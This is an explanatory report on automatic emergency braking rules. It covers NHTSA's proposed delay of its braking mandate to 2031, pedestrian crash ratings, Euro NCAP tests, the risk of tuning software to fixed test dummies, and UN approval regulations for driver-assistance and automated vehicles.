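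On November 24, 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the date for its automatic emergency braking mandate from 2029 to September 1, 2031. *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, published by the agency, says that model year 2025 cars still had trouble avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. The proposal is open for comment, so the 2029 date remains in force.

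The 2023 tests partly support the agency's case for a delay. The standard allows no contact, and even the Corolla touched a braking car ahead in three of five runs at 50 mph, though at only about 2 to 3 mph. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, called the proposal "an unnecessary delay" in a statement reproduced in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026). The group found it odd that the same department was speeding up the deployment of driverless cars, which also have to brake by themselves. NHTSA estimated in 2024 that the standard would prevent at least 362 deaths a year, so a delay would mean more deaths, although some cars will meet the requirements early.

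### Safety ratings in the United States and Europe

NHTSA also rates new cars for buyers, and in September 2026 it published its first pedestrian results. According to *Pedestrian Safety Test Results for 2027 Vehicle Models*, 102 models from ten manufacturers met the new criteria. The tests measure how badly the hood, windshield area and bumper would injure a pedestrian's head and legs, not whether the car detects the pedestrian, so a car without any sensors could pass them.

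A separate part of the programme evaluates pedestrian automatic emergency braking (AEB). NHTSA decided in December 2024 to add this evaluation from model year 2026, then postponed it by a year (NHTSA, 2025).

Euro NCAP has tested automatic emergency braking (AEB) with cyclists since 2018, according to the League of American Bicyclists' *NHTSA Webinar Slides* (2023). In the 2020s it also added tests in which the test car turns across the path of an oncoming car, or another car crosses its path from the side. A manufacturer that wants a high rating can therefore no longer design AEB to respond only to the backs of vehicles, as the whole industry did in 2016.

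Euro NCAP's cyclist dummy sits on the bicycle, and its crossing target is shaped like a small car. None of these standard American or European tests includes a person pushing a bicycle or the side of a trailer. Even so, Euro NCAP's crossing tests would probably have exposed the limits of the Williston Tesla's AEB, because NHTSA's track tests in 2016 found that the same model did not brake for a crossing car. It is less clear whether standard tests would have exposed the failure in Tempe. Volvo's own system did well when Thatcham tested it with a dummy pushing a bicycle, so a system that handles both pedestrians and cyclists may also handle the combination.

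### Designing for the test

Manufacturers know the tests in advance and can tune their software to pass them. The reflective strips that made two of the cars fail in Kidd and Spivey's tests suggest that software tuned this way could still fail with pedestrians who look different from the official dummy. If engineers measure their progress with that dummy, their software will improve most at detecting it, even if the manufacturer doesn't intend to deceive anyone.

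The usual reply is that a standard has to be fixed to be enforceable. US law requires safety standards to be practicable and stated in objective terms, and a manufacturer could reasonably object to a recall based on a test it could not repeat. Systems that manufacturers developed with such tests in mind also help real pedestrians. IIHS estimates that pedestrian AEB reduces pedestrian crashes by 25 to 27%, a figure NHTSA cites in the Federal Register.

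FMVSS 127 partly avoids the problem by specifying ranges of test conditions. NHTSA can test a car's approach to a stationary car at any speed between 6 and 50 mph, with any available setting for cruise control or regenerative braking, in which an electric car slows itself by using its motor as a generator. If a test used only one setting, the same car could pass or fail depending on which was chosen. In the 2023 tests, a BMW iX in its ordinary configuration hit a stationary dummy car in 4 of 15 runs at up to 31 mph. With its strongest regenerative braking, it avoided the dummy in all 30 runs at up to 50 mph.

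The rule does not vary the appearance of the dummies in the same way, but NHTSA could publish specifications for 20 pedestrian targets, including someone pushing a bicycle, someone in a wheelchair and a road worker in reflective clothing, and draw five at random for each model. The test would remain objective and repeatable. A model that failed with only one of the 20 would have a one in four chance of being caught, and a manufacturer with ten such models would have about a 94% chance of at least one failure. Most manufacturers would presumably test all 20 themselves. The main objections are that the extra dummies would cost money and that each would have to be shown to look realistic to cameras, radar and lidar.

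### Approval before sale

In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own cars meet federal standards. NHTSA can test a car later and seek a recall if it finds a violation or a safety defect. In Europe and many other countries, a manufacturer needs government approval before it can sell a car, usually under United Nations regulations.

UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping, in which the car drives itself until it asks the driver to take over. The system may be activated only on roads that bar pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate the two directions of traffic. The NTSB asked for this kind of limit after Williston, and the regulation makes it legally binding. Neither US-27A nor N. Mill Avenue would qualify, but the regulation would not have applied to either car, since Autopilot was a Level 2 system and Uber's Volvo was a test vehicle.

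Regulation 171 covers Level 2 systems and allows them on more kinds of road. The system must check that the driver remains engaged. The approving authority examines the manufacturer's safety documents and tests the car. The Dutch vehicle authority approved Tesla's FSD under this regulation in April 2026. According to Popa, the Dutch authority kept its safety review secret at Tesla's request, and an EU-wide vote was due in October.

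Approval lets an authority ask about crossing trucks before anyone buys the car. This helps only if the authority does ask, and outsiders cannot find out because of Dutch secrecy. American regulators ask later but often more openly. NHTSA's letters to Tesla show exactly which glare and fog crashes concern the agency, although many of the replies are confidential.

The American system has a larger gap for driverless cars, because no federal standard yet sets out how well the software has to drive. Manufacturers must certify that the vehicle meets ordinary standards, such as those for brakes and lights. NHTSA can intervene only by showing a defect, and it usually does so after crashes.

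In June 2026, the US government proposed dropping the brake pedal requirement for cars with higher levels of automation, as Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles* reports. A month later, Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported that the government was developing safety requirements for how automated vehicles behave on the road. NHTSA plans to ask for public comment and then define driving skills that it can assess with objective, repeatable tests. Avoiding a person pushing a bicycle across the road at night would be an obvious skill to include.
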